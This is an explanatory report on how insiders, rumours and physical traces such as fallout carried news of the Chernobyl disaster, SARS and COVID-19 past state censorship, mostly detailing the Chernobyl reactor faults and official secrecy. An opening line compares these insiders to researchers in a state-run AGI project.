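# Insiders and Hidden Disasters under Authoritarian States: Chernobyl, SARS, COVID-19 and the Case of an AGI Project

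## How can news of a disaster travel when the state controls the channels?

In a country where one party runs the government, the press and the courts, the first people to learn of a disaster are usually state employees such as engineers, doctors and local officials. Whether anyone else learns of it depends on what those people report and to whom, and on whether the event leaves traces that outsiders can detect. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in 1986, the SARS epidemic in China in 2002–2003 and the outbreak of COVID-19 in Wuhan in 2019–2020 are among the best-documented cases. Officials withheld or denied the news in all three, but it came out anyway. If an authoritarian government sponsored a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, the project's researchers would be in roughly the same position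 as those engineers and doctors.

### The three disasters

Early on 26 April 1986, a test at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine ended in an explosion that destroyed one of its reactors. The European Commission's *Chornobyl 40 years later* (2026) attributes the explosion to human error and flaws in the reactor's design. By its figures, about 350,000 people had to leave their homes in the years that followed, and some 600,000 men helped contain the damage. Radiation sickness killed 28 of the workers on the site within three months. The long-run death toll is still disputed. The Oman Observer's *Chernobyl, 40 years since disaster* cites a United Nations figure of 4,000 confirmed and projected deaths and a Greenpeace estimate of close to 100,000.

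Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, began in Guangdong province in southern China. The first known patient fell ill there on 16 November 2002, and the disease reached Beijing the following spring. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths worldwide. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) lists 5,327 of the cases and 349 of the deaths in mainland China, where nearly one in five patients worked in health care.

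The first known cases of COVID-19, which is caused by another new coronavirus, appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a city of about eleven million people in central China. Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from it between 2020 and 2023. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died in those years than expected from earlier trends. This estimate is higher than the reported count partly because it includes unreported COVID-19 deaths and partly because it includes deaths from indirect effects such as disrupted hospital care.

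### Terms

An *insider* is a person who knows of a danger through their work, such as a reactor engineer, a hospital doctor or an AI researcher. An *internal warning* is a report of danger to superiors or authorities inside the system. The journalist Vladimir Gubarev sent one to the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party after Chernobyl. His secret letter reported, among much else, that there had been no plan for an emergency evacuation. The letter appears in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents.

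A *disclosure* passes information to people the authorities have not cleared to receive it, such as colleagues elsewhere, the public or foreigners. In 2002, for example, the Chinese doctor Wan Yanhai released a government report on the spread of AIDS through contaminated blood in Henan province. The authorities held him for almost a month and let him go after he signed a confession to revealing state secrets. *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003), by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes his case. The US Congress set up the commission to monitor human rights and the rule of law in China.

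*Upward reporting* is the chain through which local officials inform their superiors and, eventually, the national leaders. On the morning of the Chernobyl explosion, the chain ran from the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, through the Central Committee secretary responsible for energy to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The Politburo was told that the fire was out and the reactor was undamaged.

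A *state secret* is information whose unauthorised release the law punishes as a crime against the state. It does not have to concern weapons or spies. Two people in Guangdong were convicted in 1999 of disclosing state secrets for passing on questions from a high-school entrance examination.

A *physical trace* of an event is evidence that outsiders can measure without anyone's permission, such as the radioactivity that Sweden detected two days after the Chernobyl explosion. *Corroboration* means that a second, independent source confirms a disclosure. Without it, even a true statement may persuade nobody. In 1986 American intelligence analysts dismissed as "preposterous" a correct report that two people had died on the first day at Chernobyl.

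### How a one-party state controls information

The Soviet Communist Party ruled alone, as the Chinese Communist Party does, and both have controlled information first of all by choosing who holds important posts. Party committees appoint or approve provincial governors, factory directors, newspaper editors and others in such posts, the list of which was called the *nomenklatura* in the Soviet Union. An editor or health official therefore answers to the people who can promote or dismiss them, whatever readers or patients want. In *Glavlit* (1972), an account of the Soviet censorship office, the former Soviet journalist Leonid Vladimirov wrote that he knew of only one newspaper editor who had insisted on printing a text against the censor's advice. The newspaper printed it, and the editor lost the job almost immediately. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China argued that Chinese officials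 had leverage over appointments at every outlet because they could suspend a publisher's licence. It cited a news report that two editors had lost their posts in April 2003 over a confidential SARS document.

Vladimirov describes how Glavlit, the Soviet censorship office, controlled what could be printed. A censor stamped the proofs of every newspaper, journal and book "for printing", then checked the printed copy against them and stamped it "for the public". A printing-house director who ran the presses without the first stamp risked up to eight years in prison. The censors worked from a secret index of more than 300 pages. Its opening entries included a ban on news of earthquakes, avalanches and other natural disasters on Soviet territory, and another on news of fires, explosions and accidents by air, sea and rail or in mines. Only special government permission, given case by case, could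 lift either ban. Papers could report the same events in the capitalist world freely. Anything that mentioned atomic energy, even a science-fiction story, also needed the stamp of a separate atomic censor, who could take five months to review it. Superiors punished censors only for haste and leniency, and praised them for being slow. Under such rules, newspapers could not report a reactor explosion without special permission, even if no one had yet decided to hide it. Vladimirov's experience dates mainly from the 1950s and early 1960s, so his account cannot establish exactly which rules applied in 1986, though he saw censorship becoming more severe.

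At the time of SARS, Chinese censorship relied more on deciding who could publish. Starting a newspaper without government permission and sponsorship was illegal. Private companies' websites could carry only news from government sources, not their own reporting, and a commercial news site needed more than US$100,000 in registered capital. Publishers had to register articles related to national security or social stability with the authorities and then wait 30 days. Editors also received direct instructions on what to cover. The foreign government commission that compiled this list of rules plainly disapproves of them, but it cites the specific articles of the regulations.

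The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010), the version in force when COVID-19 appeared, required every citizen, not only the press, to guard state secrets. It defined these as matters that relate to national security and interests, that officials have designated as secret through a statutory procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the latest revision keeps this definition.

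This definition appears to protect a doctor who counts patients on a ward, since nobody has classified the count, but other rules took most of that protection away. Measures from 1990 extended the scope of secrecy to any matter whose release would affect social stability or hinder important health work. In 2000 the Supreme People's Court held that information relating to national security and interests could be a state secret even if unmarked. Negligent disclosure was also a crime, and anyone who wanted to tell a foreign news agency about China's government, economy or technology needed approval first. A doctor had no reliable way to find out whether a number was secret. The commission concluded that people in Guangdong who knew of SARS in its early stages would not have been willing to publish what they knew or discuss it with foreigners. This is plausible for most people, but in April 2003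 a surgeon in Beijing, Jiang Yanyong, took hospital figures to the media.

Senior party figures and those under their patronage could voice criticism that would have been dangerous for others, and academics had some freedom at closed conferences and in small-circulation journals. But in the Soviet Union, even high office did not guarantee access to records. In December 1991 Alla Yaroshinskaya, a member of the Soviet parliament, asked to copy the Politburo's secret minutes on Chernobyl. An official told her to apply to the organisation that had classified them, the Communist Party, which Boris Yeltsin had already banned.

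Police powers over "rumours" cover conversations between ordinary people, which licensing and secrecy law miss. After Chernobyl, a major in the Ukrainian branch of the KGB, the Soviet security police, instructed informers among the foreign students in Kiev to find out who was spreading panic. In China, criminal law has since November 2015 allowed up to seven years in prison for spreading rumours about disasters. Human Rights Watch (2015), in *China*, objected that the law left "rumor" undefined and could catch people who merely shared information at odds with the official version. In lesser cases, police can use a statute on public-order offences. *Understanding China's Controversy Over Sealing Petty Offense Records* (2025) explains that a person can be detained under this statute for up to 15 days without having committed a crime in the legal sense. The state newspaper China Daily has reported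 one such administrative detention, of someone named Zhou who had admitted to faking a video to attract followers. It also quoted a law professor on the duty of online platforms to monitor and stop false information.

Zhou's video was false, but a first report of an epidemic is harder for the police to judge, because at that stage either there is no official statement to check it against or the official statement is wrong.

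### Four routes

News can go up the hierarchy, the only route the state itself provides. But every official along the way decides what to pass on, and the one at the bottom may be to blame for the disaster. In its first report to the Politburo on Chernobyl, the Energy Ministry said that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and the core was cooling down, and it relayed health officials' view that evacuation was unnecessary. Such false reports are especially harmful in a centralised state. Gubarev found that the local authorities had been unable to do anything without orders from Moscow, and Moscow had the wrong facts. Leaders can bypass the hierarchy by sending their own people. A commission left for Chernobyl the same day, and the decision to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat followed once better information had come in.

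News can also spread informally among colleagues and neighbours. Health workers in Guangdong noticed an odd pneumonia in mid-November 2002. By early January, people in the province were buying up medicines because of talk of a "mystery epidemic", more than a month before the *People's Daily* website reported five deaths under a headline saying that the outbreak was under control. News that spreads this way is fast and hard to stop, but it becomes less accurate the further it travels from the insider. After Chernobyl, the KGB overheard students in Kiev debating whether the disaster was political revenge, a punishment for Communists or karma.

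A person can carry news out to foreign reporters or to a body such as WHO. People can report things that no instrument can measure, such as the number of patients in a named hospital or an official's orders. But they risk prosecution under secrecy laws, and their reports help only if the recipient believes them. The American analysts who rejected the Chernobyl death toll had seen images of fire engines at the site and guessed that about 100 people had been near the reactor. The night shift was small, and the fire engines had arrived after the accident. A member of that shift could have corrected the analysts if they had some reason to trust that person.

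News can also get out when the disaster itself crosses a border. The first public alert about Chernobyl came from Sweden's radiation readings on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and two days before the International Atomic Energy Agency received official notice. Nobody had to take a risk to reveal it, and no censor could prevent it. A virus also crosses borders, but more slowly. In WHO's table of SARS cases, the earliest onset outside mainland China was in Hong Kong on 15 February 2003, three months after the first in Guangdong. After that, infected travellers made the outbreak unmistakable. By late March the disease had reached 13 countries, according to *Chinese pneumonia outbreak linked to SARS* (2003), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. All 27 American cases and all nine German cases were eventually found to be imported. Such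 evidence proves that something has happened and may indicate where, but it reveals little about the cause and nothing about who knew.

The routes reinforce one another. A radiation reading makes an engineer's story credible, and foreign radio stations can broadcast news that has reached them back into the country. The Soviet authorities jammed foreign broadcasts for that reason, and the censors' index forbade any mention of the jamming.

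### Who knew?

In these cases, the leaders, the public and foreigners can know different things on the same day. On the morning of 26 April 1986, members of the Politburo had heard that there had been an accident at Chernobyl but that the reactor was intact. By 12 May, their working group had a secret count of 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident in public until 14 May. The charge that the Soviet leadership hid the truth is therefore fair for May, but at least partly wrong for the first morning, when the leaders did not yet know the truth themselves.

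People in Guangdong heard rumours of SARS before foreigners had any official figures. In mid-February 2003 Chinese officials reported 305 cases up to 9 February, and in late March they reported 792 up to the end of February. The second count covers 19 more days, so new infections may explain part of the increase. Even if many of the extra cases had occurred by 9 February, that would show only that foreigners had been given too low a number. National leaders might have known the higher figure all along, or the province might have kept it from them too.

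## Why did warnings about the reactor fail to prevent Chernobyl?

The KGB collected complaints about the Chernobyl plant from 1973 onwards. In February 1984 the institute that designed the plant's reactors described a fault in their control rods in a letter addressed to the plant's director, among others. Yet the operators on duty on 26 April 1986 did not know that their emergency shutdown button could make the power rise.

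The fullest account of what people knew is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), called INSAG-7 after INSAG, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety advisory group that wrote it. It revises the group's 1986 report, which relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators. An annex contains the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl.

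### Two faults in the reactor

Chernobyl had RBMK reactors, a type that only the Soviet Union built. In the core, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the slowed neutrons split more uranium. Water carries away the heat, but it also absorbs some neutrons. *Reactivity* measures whether this chain reaction is growing. Power holds steady when reactivity is zero and climbs when reactivity is above zero.

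When the water boils, steam replaces some of it. Steam is far less dense and absorbs fewer neutrons, so more of them go on to split uranium. The power rises, which boils more water and raises the power again. Physicists express reactivity in units of β, the small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay. Control systems depend on that delay, because above 1β the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, far too fast to manage. The RBMK's designers had calculated that if all the water turned to steam, reactivity would rise at first and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations, the earliest from 1980, gave +5β.

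A new RBMK did not behave this way, because its core also held more than 200 extra neutron absorbers. As the fuel burned, operators took most of them out to get more energy from it. At Leningrad's first reactor, the measured effect of steam rose from −0.22β with 211 absorbers to +5.1β with 32. The Belarusian physicist Malko reports in *The Chernobyl Reactor* that experiments in the late 1970s had shown that richer fuel and about 80 absorbers left permanently in the core would bring the effect below 1β. The plants received both only after the accident.

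The other fault lay in the control rods, which operators lowered from above to slow the reaction. Most rods had 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below the neutron-absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. The core was seven metres high, so when the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up. The absorbing part followed slowly, taking 18 seconds to insert fully.

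This mattered little when many rods were already partly inserted. The operating reactivity margin was the absorbing power still in the core, counted in rod equivalents. Steinberg's commission cited calculations of an emergency shutdown's effect at different margins. With about 30 rods, a shutdown would strongly reduce reactivity. With 15, the legal minimum, it would reduce reactivity by less than 1β in the first six seconds. With seven, it would raise reactivity for the first eight seconds.

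On the night of the accident the margin was about eight rods. The operators were testing whether a turbine could briefly drive the pumps after losing its steam. The power had earlier dropped almost to zero, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. To compensate, they had raised nearly all the rods. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button. Alarms for excessive power followed within three seconds, and the first explosion a few seconds later. The commission concluded that the rods had started the surge and steam had then amplified it. INSAG more cautiously called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and thought the exact trigger might never be known.

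### Leningrad, 1975

Just over ten years before Chernobyl, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had exposed some of the same weaknesses. On the night of 30 November 1975, an operator disconnected the wrong turbine generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. The shift tried to restart it quickly, although xenon was building up and they had almost no control rods left to work with. Only one small region of the core came up to power. It overheated, a fuel channel burst, and workers later removed nearly a hundred damaged fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) attributes the shift's haste to pressure to meet electricity targets.

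The Leningrad plant belonged to the secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, while Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Power. According to Yusov and colleagues, the weapons ministry kept the Power Ministry's staff out of the inquiry and would not let them read its papers. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad, came to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the log, because the director had forbidden staff to share such information with Power Ministry employees. This story comes from Borets's memoirs, but INSAG also found that Chernobyl's operating staff had not known the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

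Officials attributed the accident to a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. Steinberg's commission found this unconvincing, because the weapons ministry's own experts had treated it as a design problem. In May 1976 they recommended urgent work on the emergency shutdown system. The Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster system to counter the effect of steam, but the plants got one only after the Chernobyl disaster. The ministry kept the warning from the plants, but the people who could have changed the reactor had received it. On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Council of Ministers approved the technical design of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors.

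Chernobyl's staff received one of the lessons, but not the reason for it. After 1975 the regulations required operators to shut down an RBMK if the margin fell below 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that he and his colleagues thought this rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core. The rule was also presented this way in the operating procedures.

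### Ignalina, 1983

Doubts about the RBMK predated the Leningrad accident. The historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life (2016), wrote that several Kurchatov Institute scientists had expressed concern in the early 1970s, and that more than thirty reported design flaws had not been corrected when the first reactor went into service. In the commission's report, the harshest criticism from inside the institute comes from V. P. Volkov, who argued that the RBMK's scientific managers had not understood how steam affects reactivity, had disregarded repeated signs of the problem and had given the chief designer faulty methods of calculation. Volkov concluded that an accident like Chernobyl was inevitable. But Volkov's paper dates from 1987, so it cannot show what Volkov told the institute's managers before the accident.

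There was a written warning about the control rods before the accident. In November and December 1983, physicists found the rod effect while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl, where the new reactor was unit 4, the one that later exploded. The start-up teams proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. On 23 December, the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity. It thought a closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

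The chief designer's institute, NIKIET, then informed the plants. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has an amateur translation of what appears to be NIKIET's letter, dated 2 February 1984 and signed by the deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov. The listed recipients include the Kurchatov Institute and the directors of the Chernobyl, Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants. Cherkashov called the effect "a known phenomenon" and suggested that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 rods of an RBMK-1000, the model used at Chernobyl. He also proposed lengthening the joint between rod and graphite, which would have removed the column of water at the bottom.

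Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, therefore probably received the finding, but the letter gave little cause for alarm. Cherkashov put the largest rise in reactivity measured for the 24 emergency rods at only 0.03β and wrote that no rise had ever appeared when all the rods dropped together. He also wrote that the effect occurred only when the power was concentrated low in the core. Malko points out that this was wrong, because the power at Chernobyl was concentrated towards the top just before the operator pressed the shutdown button. The proposed limit was also too weak, since by the commission's estimate operators could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods.

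No one suppressed this warning. The chief designer circulated it and promised to correct the design, but made no such changes, and the plants' operating instructions never included the proposed limit. INSAG wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The remedies were ready, and less than six weeks after the explosion officials announced several, including more absorbers, a minimum margin of 30 rods and a lower top position for the rods. Steinberg's commission took this speed as evidence that the designers had understood the danger, though it also thought they had never calculated how bad an accident could be.

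### Why the designers could leave it at that

Steinberg later told Nuclear Engineering International that economics had always taken priority over safety. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power to free its oil and gas for export. Its factories could not mass-produce the large steel vessels that pressurised-water reactors needed, but they could easily make RBMK parts. Richer fuel and permanent absorbers would also have worked against the designers' aim of getting as much energy as possible from the fuel.

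No independent body could overrule the reactor's designers. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for designing the reactor. The rules required designers to list any departures from the safety regulations and get them authorised. Steinberg's commission found that the design of Chernobyl's fourth reactor broke nine articles of the 1974 nuclear safety regulations, yet the reactor's safety report contained no such list. Since there were officially no violations, nobody worked out measures to compensate for them.

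### What the KGB reported

The KGB reported to the party leadership through its own channel, outside the two ministries. Its officers reported as early as 1973 that builders at Chernobyl were breaking the technical rules for concrete and reinforcement work. One of these reports, from April, went to the party's first secretary for the Kiev region. The Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019) summarizes the reports.

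In February 1979 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, wrote to the Central Committee in Moscow about Chernobyl's second reactor unit, then under construction. His memo (Andropov (1979), in *Shortcomings in the Construction of the Chernobyl AEhS [Atomic Power Station]*) described columns up to 100 millimetres out of line and cracks in the heavy concrete. A deputy construction chief had ordered workers to fill in a foundation over damaged waterproofing, which could let groundwater in and radioactivity out. It also reported that 170 people had been injured at the site in the first nine months of 1978. Andropov warned of possible accidents but asked for no action, and ended by saying the memo was for information. The introduction to another translation, *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl*, states that the Central Committee filed the memo away, but cites no record of what happened to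 it.

On 9 September 1982 a fuel channel burst in Chernobyl's first reactor during a trial run after maintenance. The next day the regional KGB chief, Vakulenko (1982), informed Moscow and Kiev in *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop* that specialists were replacing the channel and that the plant's rooms were not highly contaminated. A senior officer in Kiev asked for daily personal briefings. The Ukrainian party leadership also learned of the accident, from a routine bulletin that also covered foreign visitors and a suspected murder at sea. The authorities therefore knew about the accident, though they hid it from the public. INSAG later said that this accident and one at Leningrad had exposed major weaknesses in the RBMK but led to very limited changes at most.

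Over the next two years the KGB's warnings turned to the reactor's design. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, Samoilov (1983), a KGB officer in Moscow, called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants "the most dangerous". He feared that a main cooling pipe would burst at one of the older reactors, which had neither emergency flooding for the core nor a protective shell. In *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, sent to the KGB office in Pripyat in August 1984, another officer, Turko (1984), wrote that joints in Chernobyl's fuel channels had ruptured and that the plant had kept running because the power grid needed it. Specialists at Leningrad had told the KGB that an extra sleeve over the joint prevented such ruptures at their plant. Turko asked for a prompt technical analysis of units 1 and 2, whereas Andropov had not asked for anything.

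Andropov's memo and the 1982 report had both reached Moscow, so poor reporting by local staff cannot be the whole explanation, although after the explosion the KGB's chairman called for them to bear more responsibility for failing to inform headquarters about problems at the plant. The bigger limitation was that the warnings concerned concrete, pipes and missing safety systems. None of the four documents quoted here mentions the control rods or the feedback from steam, so the fourth reactor could still have exploded even if the party had acted on all four. The commission found too little research to tell whether even a protective shell would have helped much.

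### Lyubov Kovalevska's article

One warning about Chernobyl appeared in print before the accident. On 27 March 1986 the Kiev weekly *Literaturna Ukraina* published an article by Lyubov Kovalevska, a journalist from Pripyat, about defective materials and missed deliveries at the building site of the plant's fifth reactor. The warning was public, but it came only a month before the explosion and, like Andropov's memo, was about construction. Kovalevska could not have warned readers about the control rods without information that even the plant's operators lacked.

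### What the operators had not been told

Steinberg's commission concluded that before the accident RBMK operators did not know that the margin determined whether an emergency shutdown would work. But Malko writes that operators knew of the rod effect and called it the "end-rods effect". Both may be right, because an operator could have known of a small rise during rod tests without suspecting that it could make a full shutdown fail.

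The instructions also omitted other dangers. A small increase in power produces far more steam at low power than at full power, yet no rule set a minimum power. The designers had no calculations or measurements of the steam effect below half power. The control room had no display of the margin, and a computer some 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

Dyatlov, who had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room that night, went to prison for the accident. In Nuclear Engineering International he argued that the design was the "sole reason" for it. He admitted that the staff had not noticed the margin fall below 15 rods, but blamed the lack of a suitable instrument. He said an operator controlling the reactor under such conditions might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. He also argued that stopping the test would have saved nobody, because if the foreman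 had ordered a shutdown when it began, the reactor would have exploded 36 seconds earlier.

Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the commission supported much of the argument. It described how a similar disaster could have begun without any staff error. After an automatic cut in power, the margin could have fallen below 15 rods in about an hour, and trying to shut the reactor down could then have had the same result.

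INSAG largely came to accept this view and withdrew several of its earlier accusations, including the charge that the operators had broken a ban on running below 700 megawatts of heat, since no such ban had existed. It still considered their critical actions "most ill judged". They had planned the test for at least 700 megawatts, and when they could not get the power back up to that level, they went ahead at 200 instead of stopping to think. They had also raised nearly all the rods to positions from which even well-designed rods could not have stopped the reaction quickly. Dyatlov acknowledged that losing control of how power was spread through the core could cause a major accident, and the staff knew the 15-rod limit was there to prevent this. The design explains why the shutdown button set off an explosion, but calling it the "sole reason" goes too far.

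## How did the truth about Chernobyl get out?

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion until the evening of 28 April, almost three days later. By then it had evacuated the town of Pripyat, and Swedish scientists had roughly traced the source of the radioactivity falling on their country. The first announcement admitted very little. Soviet experts did not acknowledge the fault in the control rods to foreign colleagues until 1987, and the minutes of the leaders' crisis meetings appeared only in 1992, after the Soviet state had collapsed.

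### Saturday and Sunday

The reactor exploded at about 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, 26 April. Vorotnikov (1995), in *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov*, recorded how members of the Politburo were told that the reactor was undamaged. Bryukhanov, the plant's director, gave that assurance that night to a deputy head of department, who passed it to Vladimir Dolgikh, the Central Committee's secretary for energy.

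The report that Bryukhanov signed later that morning contains no such assurance. Bryukhanov (1986), in *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP*, wrote that the roof and upper walls of the reactor building had collapsed, that one man had died and that another was missing. He did not mention the state of the reactor. He called the situation in Pripyat normal and gave the radiation level beside the ruin as up to 1,000 microroentgens a second. Geist (2014), in *Political Fallout*, points out that the plant's working meters could not show more than 1,000. On Monday Dolgikh gave the Politburo a figure of 1,000 roentgens near the reactor. If he meant per hour, that is almost 300 times as much. Bryukhanov may have passed on an honest reading, but he did not mention that it was at the meters' limit, which was a warning that the true level could be higher.

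Makukhin, the first deputy energy minister, sent the party leadership his ministry's report, *About the accident At Energy Block No 4 of Chernobyl NPS* (1986), which included advice against evacuation. He wrote that 34 plant workers and firefighters were in hospital and that the explosion had happened after the reactor had stopped, which would have made the accident sound like an industrial fire. According to a second translation, the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986), the advice against evacuation came from a directorate of the health ministry.

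Some officials gave the opposite advice. Geist found in Ukrainian archives that the civil defence organisation had pressed the authorities to inform and evacuate people quickly, while the party and the KGB feared more for their legitimacy than for public health. At 8 p.m. on Saturday the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations for an evacuation, using 1,125 buses. Many accounts date the final decision to that evening, which Geist considers a mistake. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who headed the government commission, had been in Siberia and reached Chernobyl only late that night. Higginbotham, in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, dates the start of the evacuation to Sunday afternoon, almost exactly 36 hours after the explosion. Plokhy (2018), in *The Chernobyl Cover-Up*, writes that residents got 50 minutes to leave.

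### Monday in Sweden

Just before 7 a.m. on Monday, 28 April, the first employee to arrive at the Forsmark nuclear power plant, north of Stockholm, set off a radiation alarm, and so did the next. The radioactivity was on their shoes, and the managers assumed their own plant was leaking. Kyiv Post reports that they sent about 800 people away and kept only essential staff. Then they found large amounts of radioactive iodine in rainwater that had collected in a boat two or three kilometres away. Other places in Sweden and Finland were also reporting high readings.

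Reports reached the national radiation authority at about 10 a.m., and its emergency task force met half an hour later, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Around lunchtime Christer Persson, a meteorologist at the state weather institute, heard the news and used a new research model to trace the air back along the wind to somewhere around the south-western Soviet Union. He could not reach the radiation authority by telephone, so he sent a fax without telling his superiors. A defence researcher who normally monitored nuclear weapons tests concluded that the radioactive material came from a power plant. The command station at Forsmark had reached the same conclusion by 6 p.m., according to an hour-by-hour log held by Laka, a Dutch nuclear energy archive.

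The Swedish embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. They denied it, and denied it again when the embassy asked again that afternoon. Persson began to doubt the calculation. In the Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse*, an interview from forty years later, he remembers fearing that he had caused a political crisis between Sweden and a superpower. Some of the officials who denied the accident may not have known about it. According to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl*, the American-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty told its Ukrainian listeners the next day that Soviet nuclear officials had said they knew of no incident.

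That evening a Soviet newsreader read out a statement from Tass, the official news agency. Tass reported an accident at the Chernobyl plant and said that "aid is being given to those affected" (translated by Schmemann, 1986, in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*). The statement was 44 words long, but the American news agency UPI called it "unprecedented" (Christensen, 1986, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*). A teacher in Kiev told UPI (1986) that most people there had not known of the accident until the television news.

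### Did Sweden force the announcement?

The Politburo discussed Chernobyl on the same Monday, and an almost verbatim record survives as the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). Mikhail Gorbachev asked what to do about information, then proposed quickly issuing a statement that there had been an explosion. Yegor Ligachev, Alexander Yakovlev and Heydar Aliev agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". The KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, also supported an announcement, and said that the population was calm but that "only a small circle of people" knew. The Politburo resolved to publish a statement.

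Nobody mentions Sweden in the record of the meeting. The latest reading quoted there dates from 9 a.m. that day, three hours before the first reports reached the Swedish radiation authority (Soviet clocks were two hours ahead of Swedish ones). The record does not give the time of the meeting, so the leaders could have decided to speak before they heard from Stockholm. They already knew the cloud was travelling, because Ryzhkov, the prime minister, told them it had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, on Sunday.

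Gorbachev later remembered it differently, and on 3 July he demanded to know why news of the radioactive cloud had come first from the Swedes. Yuri Israel, the head of the state weather service, replied that his staff had informed the Ukrainian government at 11:20 on the Saturday morning. The Belarusian party leader said his republic had received nothing. If Gorbachev's memory was right, the Swedish news had reached him before Ryzhkov spoke about Vilnius. He may also have been exaggerating to embarrass the officials in front of him.

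The leaders' silence over the weekend is better evidence for foreign pressure. They announced nothing on Saturday, when they believed the reactor was intact, or on Sunday, when they knew enough to evacuate a town. Earlier accidents that did not contaminate foreign countries, including the one at Chernobyl in 1982, had stayed secret. But Dobrynin's remark shows that at least one leader already expected foreigners to find out, so it is too simple to say that Sweden forced the decision to speak. The Swedish inquiries probably do explain why the statement came that evening and not later in the week.

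Dobrynin overestimated the Americans. The CIA learned of the accident only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement, according to an internal memo published by the National Security Archive. American satellites and listening posts had not alerted the agency before the Swedes found radiation on workers' shoes.

An announcement could be quick without being candid. *Chernobyl at 40* (Cassidy, 2026) quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo that the public should hear that the plant had been under renovation, so that the accident would not reflect badly on Soviet reactors. Ryzhkov proposed different press releases for Soviet citizens, the allied states and the West.

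### What stayed secret

The Politburo's working group on Chernobyl began receiving hospital figures on 4 May. Two days later it received a count of 3,454 people in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness. The public figure that month, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Falls, Reactor Cooler, Soviets Declare*, was 204 people flown to Moscow hospitals, 18 of them in serious condition. Most of the 3,454 patients had no symptoms of radiation sickness, so the fairest comparison is between 204 and 367. But the public did not learn that doctors had thought it necessary to examine thousands of people.

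On 8 May the health ministry approved limits for public exposure to radiation ten times higher than the old ones, and up to fifty times higher in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, who later published the minutes, argues in an essay for the National Security Archive that this explains why hospitals soon began discharging patients in large numbers. The minutes she quotes contain no such explanation, and the number of people in hospital roughly tripled between 6 and 12 May, so it was still rising after the change. A government can have good reasons to accept higher doses in an emergency, but the Soviet government kept its decision secret from the people who would receive them.

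In a coded telegram of 21 May described by Higginbotham, a deputy health minister also told Ukrainian hospitals how to record patients who had been exposed to radiation but did not have acute radiation sickness. They were to diagnose vascular dystonia, a nervous complaint recognised in Soviet medicine, and not mention radioactivity. KGB files published by Euromaidan Press (2021) show that Kiev's regional hospital and 25 others used this diagnosis even for patients with signs of radiation sickness. The regional hospital's head physician, A. Klimenko, warned internally that it would confuse later treatment and decisions about disability pensions, and his warning survives only because the KGB recorded it.

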